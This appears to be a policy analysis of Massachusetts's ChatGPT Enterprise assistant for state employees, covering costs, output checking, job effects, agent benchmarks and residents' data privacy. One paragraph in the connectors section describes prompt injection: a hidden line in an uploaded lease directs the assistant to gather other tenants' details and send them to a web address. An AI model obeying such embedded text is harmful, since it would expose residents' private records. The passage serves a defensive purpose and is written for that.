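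Inexperienced employees may have the most trouble checking the assistant's output. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. They conclude that AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people during the task, but that differences in skill still affected how well people used the tool and how they performed without it. A new caseworker using ChatGPT might therefore write a letter that looks as good as an experienced colleague's without being able to tell whether it is right.

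The British diaries suggest that some of the reported savings come from checking less. For 51 per cent of the emails written with Copilot, employees said they had spent less time on quality checks than they otherwise would have. Some of this reduced checking is harmless, because Copilot rarely misspells a word. But only 22 per cent of diary-keepers recalled seeing false or misleading information, while 43 per cent said they had not, and that 43 per cent may have either received accurate answers or missed the mistakes.

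Better models will make errors rarer, which reduces the harm but may also make people less alert to those that remain. One possible remedy is to make employees stop and think before they accept a draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests such interruptions on realistic writing tasks in which the AI's plans contain deliberate errors. For a state agency, the simplest version would be a box where the employee must enter the regulation or record that supports each date and amount in a letter, though filling it in would also take time.

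### The break-even point

An employee whose time is worth $50 an hour, as assumed earlier, would have to save 11 to 16 minutes a month to cover the monthly licence fee of $9 to $13.

Training and integration increase the time the assistant must save to break even. If each employee spends four hours in the first year learning to use it, that adds 20 minutes a month. Four hours is not excessive, since people in the Business and Trade trial who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with the tool. If connectors, security reviews and technical support cost $2 million in the first year, or $50 per employee, that adds another 5 minutes a month. The total is 36 to 41 minutes a month, or just under two minutes per working day.

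By this measure the purchase looks safe. Even if the British estimate of 26 minutes a day were ten times too high, the remaining 2.6 minutes would cover all these costs. The greater uncertainty is whether a task still saves time after someone has checked the result properly. The net saving on a task is:

time by hand − (prompting and editing + checking + second review + average time spent repairing mistakes)

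An employee might take 20 minutes to write a benefits letter. With the assistant, prompting and editing might take 5 minutes, and checking the draft against the case file another 5. That would save 10 minutes per letter, so about four letters a month would cover the costs above.

The state's full AI policy calls for more than one level of review. If a supervisor also spends 5 minutes on the letter, the saving falls to 5 minutes. If, despite both checks, one extra letter in twenty goes out with a mistake that takes an hour to fix, that adds an average of 3 minutes per letter and leaves a saving of 2. The employee would then need to write about 20 letters a month to break even. If each mistake took two hours to fix, the assistant would add an average of one minute per letter. These figures don't include the harm to a resident who misses a deadline because the letter was wrong.

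These numbers are invented, but they show which tasks are worth giving to the assistant. An internal email needs little checking, and a mistake in it is easy to correct. A summary of a long report can save half an hour, which leaves plenty of time to check it. A short letter about someone's benefits saves little time and a mistake in it can be serious, so a well-tested template might be quicker and safer.

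A few Department for Work and Pensions employees described this problem in interviews. One went back to check whether Copilot's results were relevant and concluded, "if I had done it manually from the beginning, it would have been better".

### From saved minutes to shorter waits

A resident benefits only if employees use the saved time for work that someone is waiting for. In the Department for Work and Pensions survey, 89 per cent of those who answered a question about their saved time said they used it for other work, and about 60 per cent said they used it to improve quality or to plan. Interviewees mentioned project delivery and supporting senior leaders. Some Business and Trade employees used the time for training or a lunchtime walk. A person waiting for a decision on food benefits would not notice most of these uses, though they may all be worthwhile.

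How much the saved time shortens the wait also depends on what is causing it. If an office receives 100 applications a day but has only enough staff to decide 98, its backlog grows by two a day. If the assistant frees 3 per cent of the caseworkers' time and they spend it on applications, they can decide about 101 a day, and the backlog begins to shrink. But if most applications are held up because employers haven't sent pay records, the same saving will barely shorten the wait.

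Managers would have to ask for the extra decisions, and so far few seem to have done so. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries. Among those with experience of generative AI, 79 per cent said it had improved their productivity, but only 29 per cent said it had increased what their employer expected of them. In the United States, fewer than 20 per cent reported higher expectations. The respondents came from a paid online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than most public employees.

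The researchers worry that higher demands will absorb the time workers save. For residents, though, the purpose of the assistant is to let caseworkers handle more cases. The Massachusetts unions fear that targets will rise in this way. The state can hardly promise both shorter waits and unchanged workloads, unless slow drafting was what delayed cases.

Pennsylvania has begun to publish figures closer to what residents experience, though they concern specialised tools. Its document checker had scanned nearly 400,000 uploads since October 2025 and flagged about 30 per cent for problems that could delay a case. Its rebuilt unemployment chatbot handled about 65 per cent more conversations without passing them to an employee. Neither figure shows whether people got their benefits sooner. Some flagged documents may have been legible, and some people may have given up on the chatbot.

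### What Massachusetts would have to measure

The state would need records from before each agency receives the assistant, because it cannot recreate them afterwards. It should collect the same information from comparable offices that do not yet have access:

- The time from opening a task to final approval, taken from computer records instead of employees' memories. This must include second reviews and any later corrections.
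- The accuracy of finished letters and summaries, as scored by people who do not know which ones involved AI.
- The share of deliberate errors that reviewers catch. EOTSS could put 200 of them into practice drafts that never reach the public. If reviewers caught 80 per cent, the true rate would probably be within about six percentage points of that.
- The number of letters that agencies reissue and decisions that they reverse on appeal.
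- How long residents wait for a decision, and how many of their calls go unanswered.
- The full cost, including usage credits, consultants and the hours employees spend in training.

Agencies should look at these figures separately for each kind of task, since a good result for summaries could hide a bad one for benefits letters. EOTSS should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the assistant from a task. Sharma told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she knew of no politician who would enjoy announcing that an AI pilot had been a mistake.

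## Will it replace state workers?

If the assistant helps staff work faster, an agency can handle more cases, spend longer on each one or employ fewer people. The Healey administration says it does not intend to replace anyone. Its assurances are firmest about layoffs, but agencies can also shrink by leaving vacant jobs unfilled, so the answer depends on whether that counts as replacing workers.

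### Four meanings of "replace"

Imagine a state call centre with 100 clerks, where AI tools free a tenth of everyone's time. Any of these outcomes could follow:

| Outcome | At the call centre | Do official statements rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | The agency dismisses ten clerks | Yes, as a statement of intent |
| Unfilled posts | Ten clerks retire or resign, and the agency hires nobody in their place | Not clearly |
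| Growth without hiring | Calls rise by a tenth, and the same 100 clerks answer them | No, this is one of the aims |
| Changed duties | All 100 clerks stay, but spend less time on routine calls and more on hard cases | No |

Myers said the state is not replacing workers, MASSterList reported. The most natural reading is that nobody will lose a job to the assistant. Officials also said they wanted to improve efficiency "rather than eliminate positions", according to CBS News. That seems to cover vacant positions too, since the state can also eliminate those. But the statement describes the purpose of the purchase and doesn't promise that every vacancy will be filled. A budget office could still cut a vacant position to save money and rely on the assistant to do the work.

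Part of the administration's case for the assistant is that the state can meet demand "without adding headcount", as CommonWealth Beacon summarised it. Nobody loses a job that way, but the state hires fewer people than it otherwise would. The administration's denial that the assistant will replace workers is therefore consistent with its fiscal argument only if "replacing workers" means removing people who already have jobs.

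Snyder more or less conceded that duties would change when he said the assistant does "a slice of the job". The FAQ's promise about job descriptions doesn't prevent this, because a description can stay accurate while the balance of tasks changes.

### The hiring freeze came first

The number of state workers was falling when the assistant arrived, for a reason other than the assistant. *Massachusetts' State Government Workforce* (Blank, 2026) reports that agencies under the governor had 46,408 full-time-equivalent positions in the 2025 fiscal year, a record and 10.6 per cent more than three years earlier. (Two half-time employees count as one full-time equivalent. The figure is higher than the "nearly 40,000" in the assistant's announcement, so the two presumably cover different groups.) A slightly different series from the state's Human Resources Division shows a drop of 743 positions, or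 1.6 per cent, from 46,286 in the last quarter of that fiscal year to 45,543 in the quarter ending 31 March 2026.

The assistant can't have caused much of this, because its first users, the staff of one office, got it about six weeks before the period ended. The more likely cause is a hiring freeze that took effect on 27 May 2025, almost four months before the state invited bids for the assistant. *Governor Healey Announces Executive Branch Hiring Freeze* (Massachusetts Governor's Office, 2025) gave federal funding cuts, economic uncertainty and a tight state budget as the reasons, and did not mention AI. The freeze exempted some jobs, including public safety officers and direct care providers. Blank says the freeze appeared to remain in effect in some form through the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June.

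Healey had also limited hiring in April 2024, when tax collections were weak. The executive branch had added 1,304 people by that June, according to New England Public Media's *More than 1,300 added to payroll amid Healey 'hiring controls'* (2024). Hiring limits in Massachusetts follow the budget, and agencies still do some hiring under them. A simple comparison of headcount before and after the assistant was introduced would therefore mostly measure the state's finances.

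About 4,000 employees leave the executive branch in a typical year, so roughly 3,000 would have left during those three quarters. If the net loss was 743, the state left about a quarter of the vacated posts unfilled. Blank recommends the same rate as a long-term policy. He wants the governor to leave 1,000 posts a year unfilled for five years, which he estimates would eventually save $525 million a year.

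The Pioneer Institute presented one proposal as a way to eliminate 5,000 positions "without layoffs". A government could therefore keep a promise of no layoffs and still eliminate that many jobs, about 11 per cent of the workforce.

Blank connects this plan to AI, writing that AI need not lead to any layoffs but that administrative roles will become less necessary over time. His main example is call centres and similar functions, which he says account for thousands of full-time positions at agencies such as MassHealth and the Department of Revenue. He argues that as good chatbots take over routine questions, agencies should not always replace the people who leave, and staffing should end up "much less, but not zero". This is a think tank's advice to the governor, but it shows how AI could reduce state employment even if officials kept every assurance about layoffs.

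Retirements would make it easy to reduce staff, since 17 per cent of executive-branch workers are 60 or older. Blank also wants to use AI to preserve what these workers know. In New Jersey, an agency built an assistant called "Ask Claudia", named after an employee close to retirement whom colleagues asked about difficult benefits eligibility questions. The tool helps less experienced staff, who still make the decisions, but it also removes one of the strongest reasons to fill an expert's post quickly.

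The financial incentive to replace workers is large compared with the price of the assistant. Blank puts average pay at $105,154 per full-time position, before insurance and other costs. At that rate, the reported $4.3 million annual contract equals the pay of about 41 employees. The state could recover the whole fee by not filling about 1 per cent of the jobs that employees leave in a year, a change too small to see in total headcount.

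### Pennsylvania's statement on jobs

Pennsylvania, which has used ChatGPT longer than Massachusetts, stresses that AI tools have improved efficiency without eliminating jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In his letter to employees, Governor Shapiro wrote that the state was not adopting the tools "with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI".

The statement is believable for the period it covers. By August 2026 only 721 people had ChatGPT Enterprise, and employees mostly used AI for fairly basic work such as reading handwritten clemency applications and sorting customer requests. Shapiro also said the pilot had helped cut 30 days from the time needed to bring a new employee on board, which would fill vacancies faster. But Pennsylvania's statement didn't include the number of unfilled posts or an estimate of how many people the state would have hired without AI.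 So it is reasonable evidence that there were no early layoffs, but weak evidence about whether AI slowed hiring.

Catanese, the union president who negotiated Pennsylvania's AI agreement, said most of his members had serious concerns about the long term, though some thought the tools could lighten their workload. Sharma, the Fordham law professor, saw a risk that governments short of money might be tempted to spend less on employees and more on technology. Massachusetts fits that description better than most governments, because it has a tight budget, a hiring freeze and a cheap assistant.

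### Evidence from the wider economy

Healey told the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce in March, a month after the launch, that she was concerned about worker displacement, MASSterList reported. National figures give some grounds for her concern. Employers cited AI as a reason for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The 2026 figure was 21 per cent of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Insurers were among the companies citing AI in November, and much of their office work resembles that of a benefits agency.

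These are the reasons employers gave for cuts, and a company may blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never filled.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published a report on those missing jobs in November 2026. The researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present and compared the result with actual employment. The trend predicted 33.4 million such jobs, but the country had about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers had not hired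 them in the first place.

They also cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap. The timing supports that caution, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few employers could have reorganised their work around it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old rate.

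The report's figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, that share had hardly changed. This does not prove that AI was the cause, because the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

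In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed data from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, even after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks and customer support, about their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent in either. Users saved about 3 per cent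 of their working time, or 14 minutes of an eight-hour day, which may be too little for an employer to reorganise a job around.

Both results could be right. Young recruits are a small part of any workforce, so a sharp drop in hiring them might barely change the average for all workers. The Danish surveys also ended before AI could complete many long tasks. For Massachusetts, the two studies together suggest that slower hiring is a likelier early effect than layoffs, which are harder for a government than for a company. Blank notes that layoffs often require union negotiations or legislation, and that seniority rules usually shift the loss to junior staff. Slower hiring would also fall mainly on younger people, and job applicants have no union to bargain for them.

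### From a slice of the job to a whole project

Snyder's "slice of the job" remark is reassuring only if the slice stays small. At the panel where Myers spoke, State Senator Barry Finegold drew a comparison with bookkeeping, saying that 400,000 bookkeepers lost their jobs in the decades after computers became widely available, although the number of accountants and financial analysts grew rapidly. Accounting programs also did only a slice of a bookkeeper's job, but businesses needed fewer bookkeepers once the programs did the most time-consuming part.

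AI can now also do more than separate parts of a job. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using other software, without a new prompt for each step. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents complete paid freelance work from start to finish. It used 240 projects that professionals had already done, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges compared its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges thought a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

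| Date | Best agent | An OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% (Manus) | 1.7% (GPT-5) |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 6.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | About 21% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The middle row comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose from six of 240 projects to about 99 in thirteen months. Some of the improvement came from a better setup for the agents, which in the mid-2026 test had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts before submission.

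The OpenAI column matters most to Massachusetts. OpenAI made its final offer to the state in October 2025, when GPT-5 completed fewer than one project in fifty. A year later, another OpenAI model completed about one in five. It is not known which models state employees can use, but a description of the assistant based on what it could do when OpenAI bid would already be out of date.

### Why a freelance project is not a state job

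Unlike the freelance projects in the index, a benefits case often doesn't come with everything needed to complete it. The caseworker may have to notice that a pay stub is missing, phone the applicant, and decide whether an explanation is credible. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required client contact or teamwork, and they warn that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work.

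Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a worker to gather context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models earned an average of 65 per cent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later test of six models, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3 per cent on the freelance index.

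Failures also do more harm in government. A client who receives a bad logo can refuse to pay, but a family that receives a wrong notice may lose food benefits before anyone corrects it. Even at 41.3 per cent, most of the projects fell short, so somebody has to find out which ones. The index's judges took an average of 11.4 minutes to check each project, and they had a professional's version to compare it with, which a caseworker would not have. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the 6.3 per cent from human judges.

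The index may understate the risk to office jobs, though, because many of its projects involve 3D models, video or design, where agents often produced crude or broken files. The early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to what state employees do. Mazeika and colleagues cite other research in which AI came near human quality on shorter writing, web search and administrative tasks, so an agent that fails at design work might still assemble a permit file quite well.

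### The agents in the contract

Massachusetts's contract already includes some of the tools needed to hand whole tasks to AI, namely custom agents, connectors and Codex. A custom agent may be no more than a chatbot with standing instructions, but Codex can do more. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran OpenAI's models in a version of Codex that it had modified to operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. A state agency would need similar additions, security approval and probably a larger budget, since the Center allowed $50 or more per project, several times the monthly price of a Massachusetts licence.

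The "human at the helm" rule would limit what agents may do, but not how many people an agency employs, so one person could check work that several colleagues used to do. Suppose ten caseworkers spend 40 per cent of their time drafting notices, and checking an agent's drafts takes a quarter as long as writing them. The agent would free 30 per cent of the team's time, the equivalent of three people. About 9 per cent of state employees leave each year, so the team could shrink from ten to seven in about four years without layoffs or breaking the rule.

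It could equally keep all ten and process cases faster. The governor and the legislature, not the technology, decide between these outcomes through the budget, and agency heads do so each time they ask to fill a post.

### Figures that would settle it

Layoffs are the easiest outcome to check, because the state knows why each employee left. To detect unfilled posts, the state would have to publish how many people left each quarter and how many of them it replaced, by agency and job title. The Human Resources Division already reports total headcount and departures, but information is missing on when each agency got the assistant and which jobs use custom agents.

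With those dates, analysts could separate the assistant's effect from the freeze's by comparing clerks at agencies that use custom agents with clerks in similar jobs at agencies that don't, since the same hiring limits apply to both. If the agencies with agents replaced 60 of every 100 clerks who left and the others replaced 75, the gap would suggest that about 15 posts went unfilled because of the agents. With only 100 departures in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about 2 per cent of the time. Analysts would also have to check that both groups of agencies had replaced staff at similar rates before the agents arrived, in case struggling agencies were the first to adopt them.

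Workload figures would show growth without hiring. An agency that handled 10 per cent more applications with the same staff, and without longer waits or more overtime, would have absorbed work that might once have required new employees. The use of consultants could obscure this change, because an agency that leaves posts empty and pays contractors to do the work has not replaced anyone with AI. State government spent $1.2 billion on consultants in the 2025 fiscal year, by Blank's count. The best evidence of changed duties would be requests to reclassify jobs and regular surveys of how employees spend their time.

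Giella reports that three states have begun to require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. A similar rule would reveal little about the Massachusetts executive branch, where agencies are more likely to leave vacancies unfilled than to lay people off. The budget office could instead require an agency to state, whenever it gives up a vacant post, whether it expects AI to do any of the work.

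## Is residents' data protected?

The state promises that nothing employees type into the assistant will train public AI models. This removes the danger that a model trained on a resident's file could memorise parts of it and repeat them to a stranger. But even without training on a record, a company can store it for years, let an administrator read it, lose it to a hacker or hand it over under a court order, and the state has said much less about those risks.

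### From the prompt to deletion

An employee who handles rental assistance might paste a paragraph from a tenant's file, including the tenant's name, address and income, into the assistant and ask for a clearer letter. Under EOTSS's AI policy, the employee should first consult the agency's legal and security teams and leave out any details the letter doesn't need. Often, replacing the name with "the tenant" would be enough. The state has not described any filter that would stop an employee who forgot to take these steps.

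The text then goes to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI tells business customers that it encrypts their data in transit and in storage. Encryption protects the tenant if someone taps the connection or steals a disk. OpenAI's own systems can still read the text, because the model can only work on readable text. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, customers can also control their own encryption keys, which gives them more say over who can unlock stored data. Massachusetts has not said whether it controls its own keys.

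The state promises in its *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* that prompts are not "shared outside state government". That cannot be literally true, since OpenAI, a private company, has to receive each prompt to answer it. The state probably means that OpenAI may not pass the text on to anyone else.

Snyder's statements about location are also hard to interpret. He told CBS News at the launch that "all of our data will be within the commonwealth", and later told CommonWealth Beacon that OpenAI must ensure the data "remains in Massachusetts". Taken literally, this means OpenAI stores and processes the state's data on servers in Massachusetts. That would be much narrower than the promise in Carahsoft's guide to the federal version, which allows storage anywhere in the United States. Snyder may instead have meant that the data stays inside the state's own workspace. The contract's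 wording would settle the point, but the tenant has more reason to care about access and deletion, because keeping a server in Massachusetts doesn't make it harder to hack.

By default, ChatGPT Enterprise keeps a chat until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's training site. The customer can set a shorter period for the whole workspace, with a minimum of 90 days. OpenAI then has up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its systems, or longer if the law requires it to keep the data, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline*. On the shortest setting, a chat from 1 March would expire on 30 May and could remain on OpenAI's systems until 29 June. On the default setting, the tenant's address could remain there for years if the user doesn't delete the chat.

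Massachusetts has not published its retention setting, and its contract may have stricter deletion terms than OpenAI's standard ones. The shortest setting may not suit the state, because agencies have to keep some records for fixed periods and OpenAI cautions that a short retention period leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to draw on.

The assistant's memory feature may keep a second copy of some details from chats. The state's examples, an employee's preferences and role, are harmless, but the FAQ does not rule out facts about residents. If an employee asked about the same tenant every day for a week, the assistant might save details of the case. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not erase what memory has saved from it, so the employee might have to delete both. OpenAI lets customers control which features their employees can use, so the simplest precaution would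 be for the state to turn memory off for teams that handle residents' records.

### Who can read a chat

Other ChatGPT customers cannot see the tenant's details, and neither can the employee's colleagues or managers. Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that the data is "not accessible by even other ChatGPT users in the same office".

Administrators may be able to read employees' chats. OpenAI told the state in its bid that they could track each person's use of advanced features, but this tracking shows how many credits someone has used, not what they wrote. A newsletter article, The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats*, quotes revised OpenAI terms under which administrators "can view, access, export, and delete end user conversations". The article does not identify which of OpenAI's business plans the change covers, so it may not apply to Massachusetts. But ChatGPT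 Enterprise includes a compliance interface that organisations use to retrieve chats for audits and legal requests.

Snyder's statement is compatible with these terms, because an employee's manager is not usually the workspace administrator. The employee FAQ mentions only logs of "basic system activity", which might mean sign-in times rather than the text of prompts. Still, employees should assume that the state can read their chats if it has a legal reason to.

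Residents may benefit from that access. If an employee pasted in a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers by mistake, someone else would need to be able to find the chat, delete it and warn the people listed.

Snyder said the state conducts regular technical reviews to check that the contract's protections work in practice. Such reviews are better evidence than a promise, but the state does not appear to have published any results. He also argued that a leak "would be a public embarrassment" for OpenAI. That gives the company a reason to prevent leaks, but it would not help a tenant whose address had already become public.

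### Connectors and closed workspaces

Without a connector, OpenAI receives only what the employee types or uploads. If an employee using a connector asks why a tenant's payment is late, the software might retrieve the whole application, two letters and a caseworker's notes about a divorce. The state's rule to use as little personal data as possible is much harder to follow when software selects the passages.

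A connector also depends on the permissions in the system behind it. If an agency has let 500 people open a shared folder that only 20 of them need, the assistant can make the folder's contents easy to find for the other 480. They could already open the folder, but few would have known what to look for. So an agency would have to review who can open each folder before connecting it.

Documents from outside the government create a further risk. A model processes retrieved text together with the employee's request, and it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Someone could hide a line in an uploaded lease that instructs the assistant to look up other tenants and send their details to a web address. This attack, called prompt injection, works only if the assistant has both access to the records and some way to send data out. An agency can reduce the danger by never giving the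 assistant both.

When a connector links ChatGPT to another company's service, that company's terms may also apply. They do under the OpenAI terms that Carahsoft publishes for federal buyers, but the Massachusetts contract may differ. The state does control which sources its agencies connect, because OpenAI leaves that choice to the customer.

Snyder gave few details about the closed workspaces planned for agencies with regulated data. A separate workspace would normally have its own user list, connectors and retention settings, so a thief who stole an RMV clerk's password could not use it to enter the MassHealth workspace.

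The workspace for health data needs a signed agreement as well as separation, because HIPAA requires a company that handles patients' information for a health programme to agree to safeguard it and report breaches. According to HigherGov's summary, the state required bidders to show that they could handle protected health information. The state does not appear to have announced that the workspace has opened. HIPAA would not cover the tenant's income in a rental-assistance file, so whether the employee handling that file gets a closed workspace depends on what the state counts as regulated data.

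### The federal security authorisation

In February 2026 Uyterhoeven argued that OpenAI had not passed FedRAMP, the federal government's independent security review, and relied on Microsoft's certification instead. She said Anthropic had passed the review on its own.

That criticism no longer holds. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its own FedRAMP authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise. The claim may already have been out of date when Uyterhoeven made it, because the FedRAMP listing linked from the announcement shows a service certified as of 9 January, about a month before her newsletter. It is unclear why OpenAI would have waited until April to announce it.

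Part of her argument still holds, because she was writing about the highest level of review, which is for systems where a breach could cause severe harm. OpenAI's authorisation is at the Moderate level, one step below. Medical and benefits records for much of the state's population might well justify the highest level.

The authorisation may not apply to the Massachusetts workspace. It covers a separate version of the product, with tighter access restrictions and fewer features, and OpenAI cannot convert an existing workspace to it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. The company can move a customer's users and chats to a new workspace once, but the customer must then set up its rules again. Massachusetts launched its assistant ten weeks before OpenAI announced the authorisation, so the state probably started on the ordinary version, and it has not said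 whether it has moved.

Moving to the FedRAMP version would have drawbacks. It offers only an ordinary chat mode on the web, and its search uses saved copies of web pages, which may be out of date. An employee checking a rule that changed last week could get the old one. The FedRAMP version also has the same retention policies as ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise, so moving would not by itself delete the tenant's details any sooner.

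Ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise has also had some outside scrutiny. OpenAI has completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent auditor examines a company's security controls. The state says on its *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* page that it has "thoroughly reviewed" the vendor's security and privacy controls against its own standards. Residents could not tell from any of these reviews whether a particular agency had set its connectors and permissions correctly.

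### Requests from the public

Anyone can request a Massachusetts agency's records, which may include employees' chats. The public records law exempts medical files and details whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, so an agency could normally black out a tenant's name and income. But someone would have to find those details first, and they can appear in many places in a long chat.

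Local governments in Washington State have already had to release thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations to a reporter at the public radio station KNKX, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). Staff had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft letters seeking state and federal money. Many of the resulting documents had no clear label disclosing the use of AI, contrary to the state's guidelines.

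That case shows why blocking all access to chats would be a poor way to protect privacy. Without the logs, nobody outside those governments could have found out that staff were ignoring the labelling rule. Massachusetts has a similar rule, and its logs could show whether employees follow it.

Pennsylvania was more restrictive about releasing chats. WITF, a public broadcaster, requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies. Governor Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were personal working notes and internal deliberations. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed in February 2026. WITF received one chat from the pilot, in which an employee asked for a summary of an article on zoning reform. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, said each chat is still "presumptively public" unless an agency proves that an exemption applies.

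Massachusetts law also exempts from public disclosure some documents about policies that an agency is still developing. An agency might use that exemption for a chat about a draft regulation, but the argument would be weaker for a chat that only turned a finished decision into a letter.

### Subpoenas and federal demands

A court can compel either the state or OpenAI, which holds the data, to produce a chat. Deleting the chat may not prevent this. The State of Utah's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) May Not Keep Your Secrets* (2025), a draft privacy alert, lists court orders and subpoenas first among the reasons that data may survive deletion. OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats has an exception for legal requirements. According to The Ledger, OpenAI's revised terms also allow it to keep deleted chats longer when reasonably necessary to protect its services or prevent harm to others.

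An older law, the Fair Information Practices Act, gives Massachusetts residents some protection. State agencies that hold personal data must generally notify people before releasing it under a subpoena, early enough for them to ask a court to block the demand. A demand sent straight to OpenAI is more worrying, because the state might not know about it in time. A good contract would require OpenAI to tell the state promptly and refer the demand to it. Uyterhoeven asked for the data processing agreement, where such a clause would normally appear, but no published account of the contract mentions such a clause.

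The federal government has already demanded data on people who receive SNAP food benefits. It asked states for names, Social Security numbers, home addresses and immigration statuses going back to 2020, and threatened to withhold administrative funding from states that refused, The Shoestring reported. Massachusetts and 20 other states sued. In 2025 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, blocked the demand because the data could have gone to agencies unconnected with SNAP, potentially for immigration enforcement. On 26 February 2026 she barred the Department of Agriculture from penalising the states while the case continued.

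Those demands were for benefits data in general, not for ChatGPT logs. A federal agency that wanted a list of recipients would find the state's benefits database much more useful than thousands of untidy chats. But a chat can contain details that are not in the database, such as a caller's remark that a cousin without legal status is living in the apartment. The remark would be in the chat only if an employee entered it. The executive order behind the demands covers "data generated by" federally funded state programmes, and it is unclear whether that includes text written by AI.

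### The state's other AI tools

Much of the strongest evidence of weak privacy practice in Massachusetts concerns tools other than the ChatGPT assistant. The Shoestring obtained part of an internal EOTSS survey showing at least 40 uses of AI that agencies had started or might soon start. After months of negotiation, EOTSS withheld all details of 31 of those uses. It also withheld cost and usage reports and technical logs that could have confirmed its claims about handling sensitive data.

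EOTSS released information on nine, and none had a privacy impact assessment on record. Such an assessment is a written review, ideally done before launch, of what personal data a system handles and how the agency protects it. The survey's spreadsheet had fields for these assessments, but they were blank. Christopher Smith, the EOTSS spokesperson, did not directly answer a question about them.

A blank field could mean that nobody did an assessment, or that someone did one but didn't record it. Some of the nine tools hardly need one. The RMV's virtual assistant answers questions from public web pages, and another tool matches mentors with employees at the transportation department. The omission matters much more for the tools that process Social Security numbers and Medicaid data. EOTSS's published AI policy does not require a privacy impact assessment by name, so the blanks do not prove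 that anyone broke the policy. But they are hard to reconcile with the principle on EOTSS's website that privacy protections should be part of a system "from development to deployment and beyond".

The Shoestring described nine tools, not including the ChatGPT assistant, so its findings do not show whether the state assessed the assistant. The assistant could access more kinds of personal data than any of those nine.

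| Tool | Residents' data involved | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT assistant | Anything employees enter or connect | OpenAI's service, under a contract that bars training on it |
| Benefits-call summariser | Social Security numbers and medical details, possibly immigration status | Summaries go into the state's benefits system |
| MassHealth call tool | Health information covered by HIPAA | Accenture's servers |
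| RMV virtual assistant | Questions typed by the public | A chatbot on the state website |

The benefits-call summariser at the Department of Transitional Assistance has some safeguards. Callers can opt out, and the department keeps the summary but discards the full transcript. But the tool's survey entry listed its data plan as something to "be defined during the requirements gathering and design phases", even though caseworkers were already using it on live calls. The department also refused to release the model's instructions on what to include in a summary, calling them proprietary. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the summaries are meant to include immigration status when a caller mentions it.

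MassHealth was piloting a similar Accenture tool for the call centre that works out whether another insurer should pay a member's medical bills first. It runs on Accenture's servers, not in the state's "sandbox". Using a contractor's servers is common and can be secure, but the state's assurances about the walled-off ChatGPT workspace don't apply to this tool. The Shoestring's second article, *Mass. resident data may train the next generation of AI*, reports that the promise of a walled-off system also covers the state's other AI tools. In the first article, however, Christopher Smith was speaking about the assistant.

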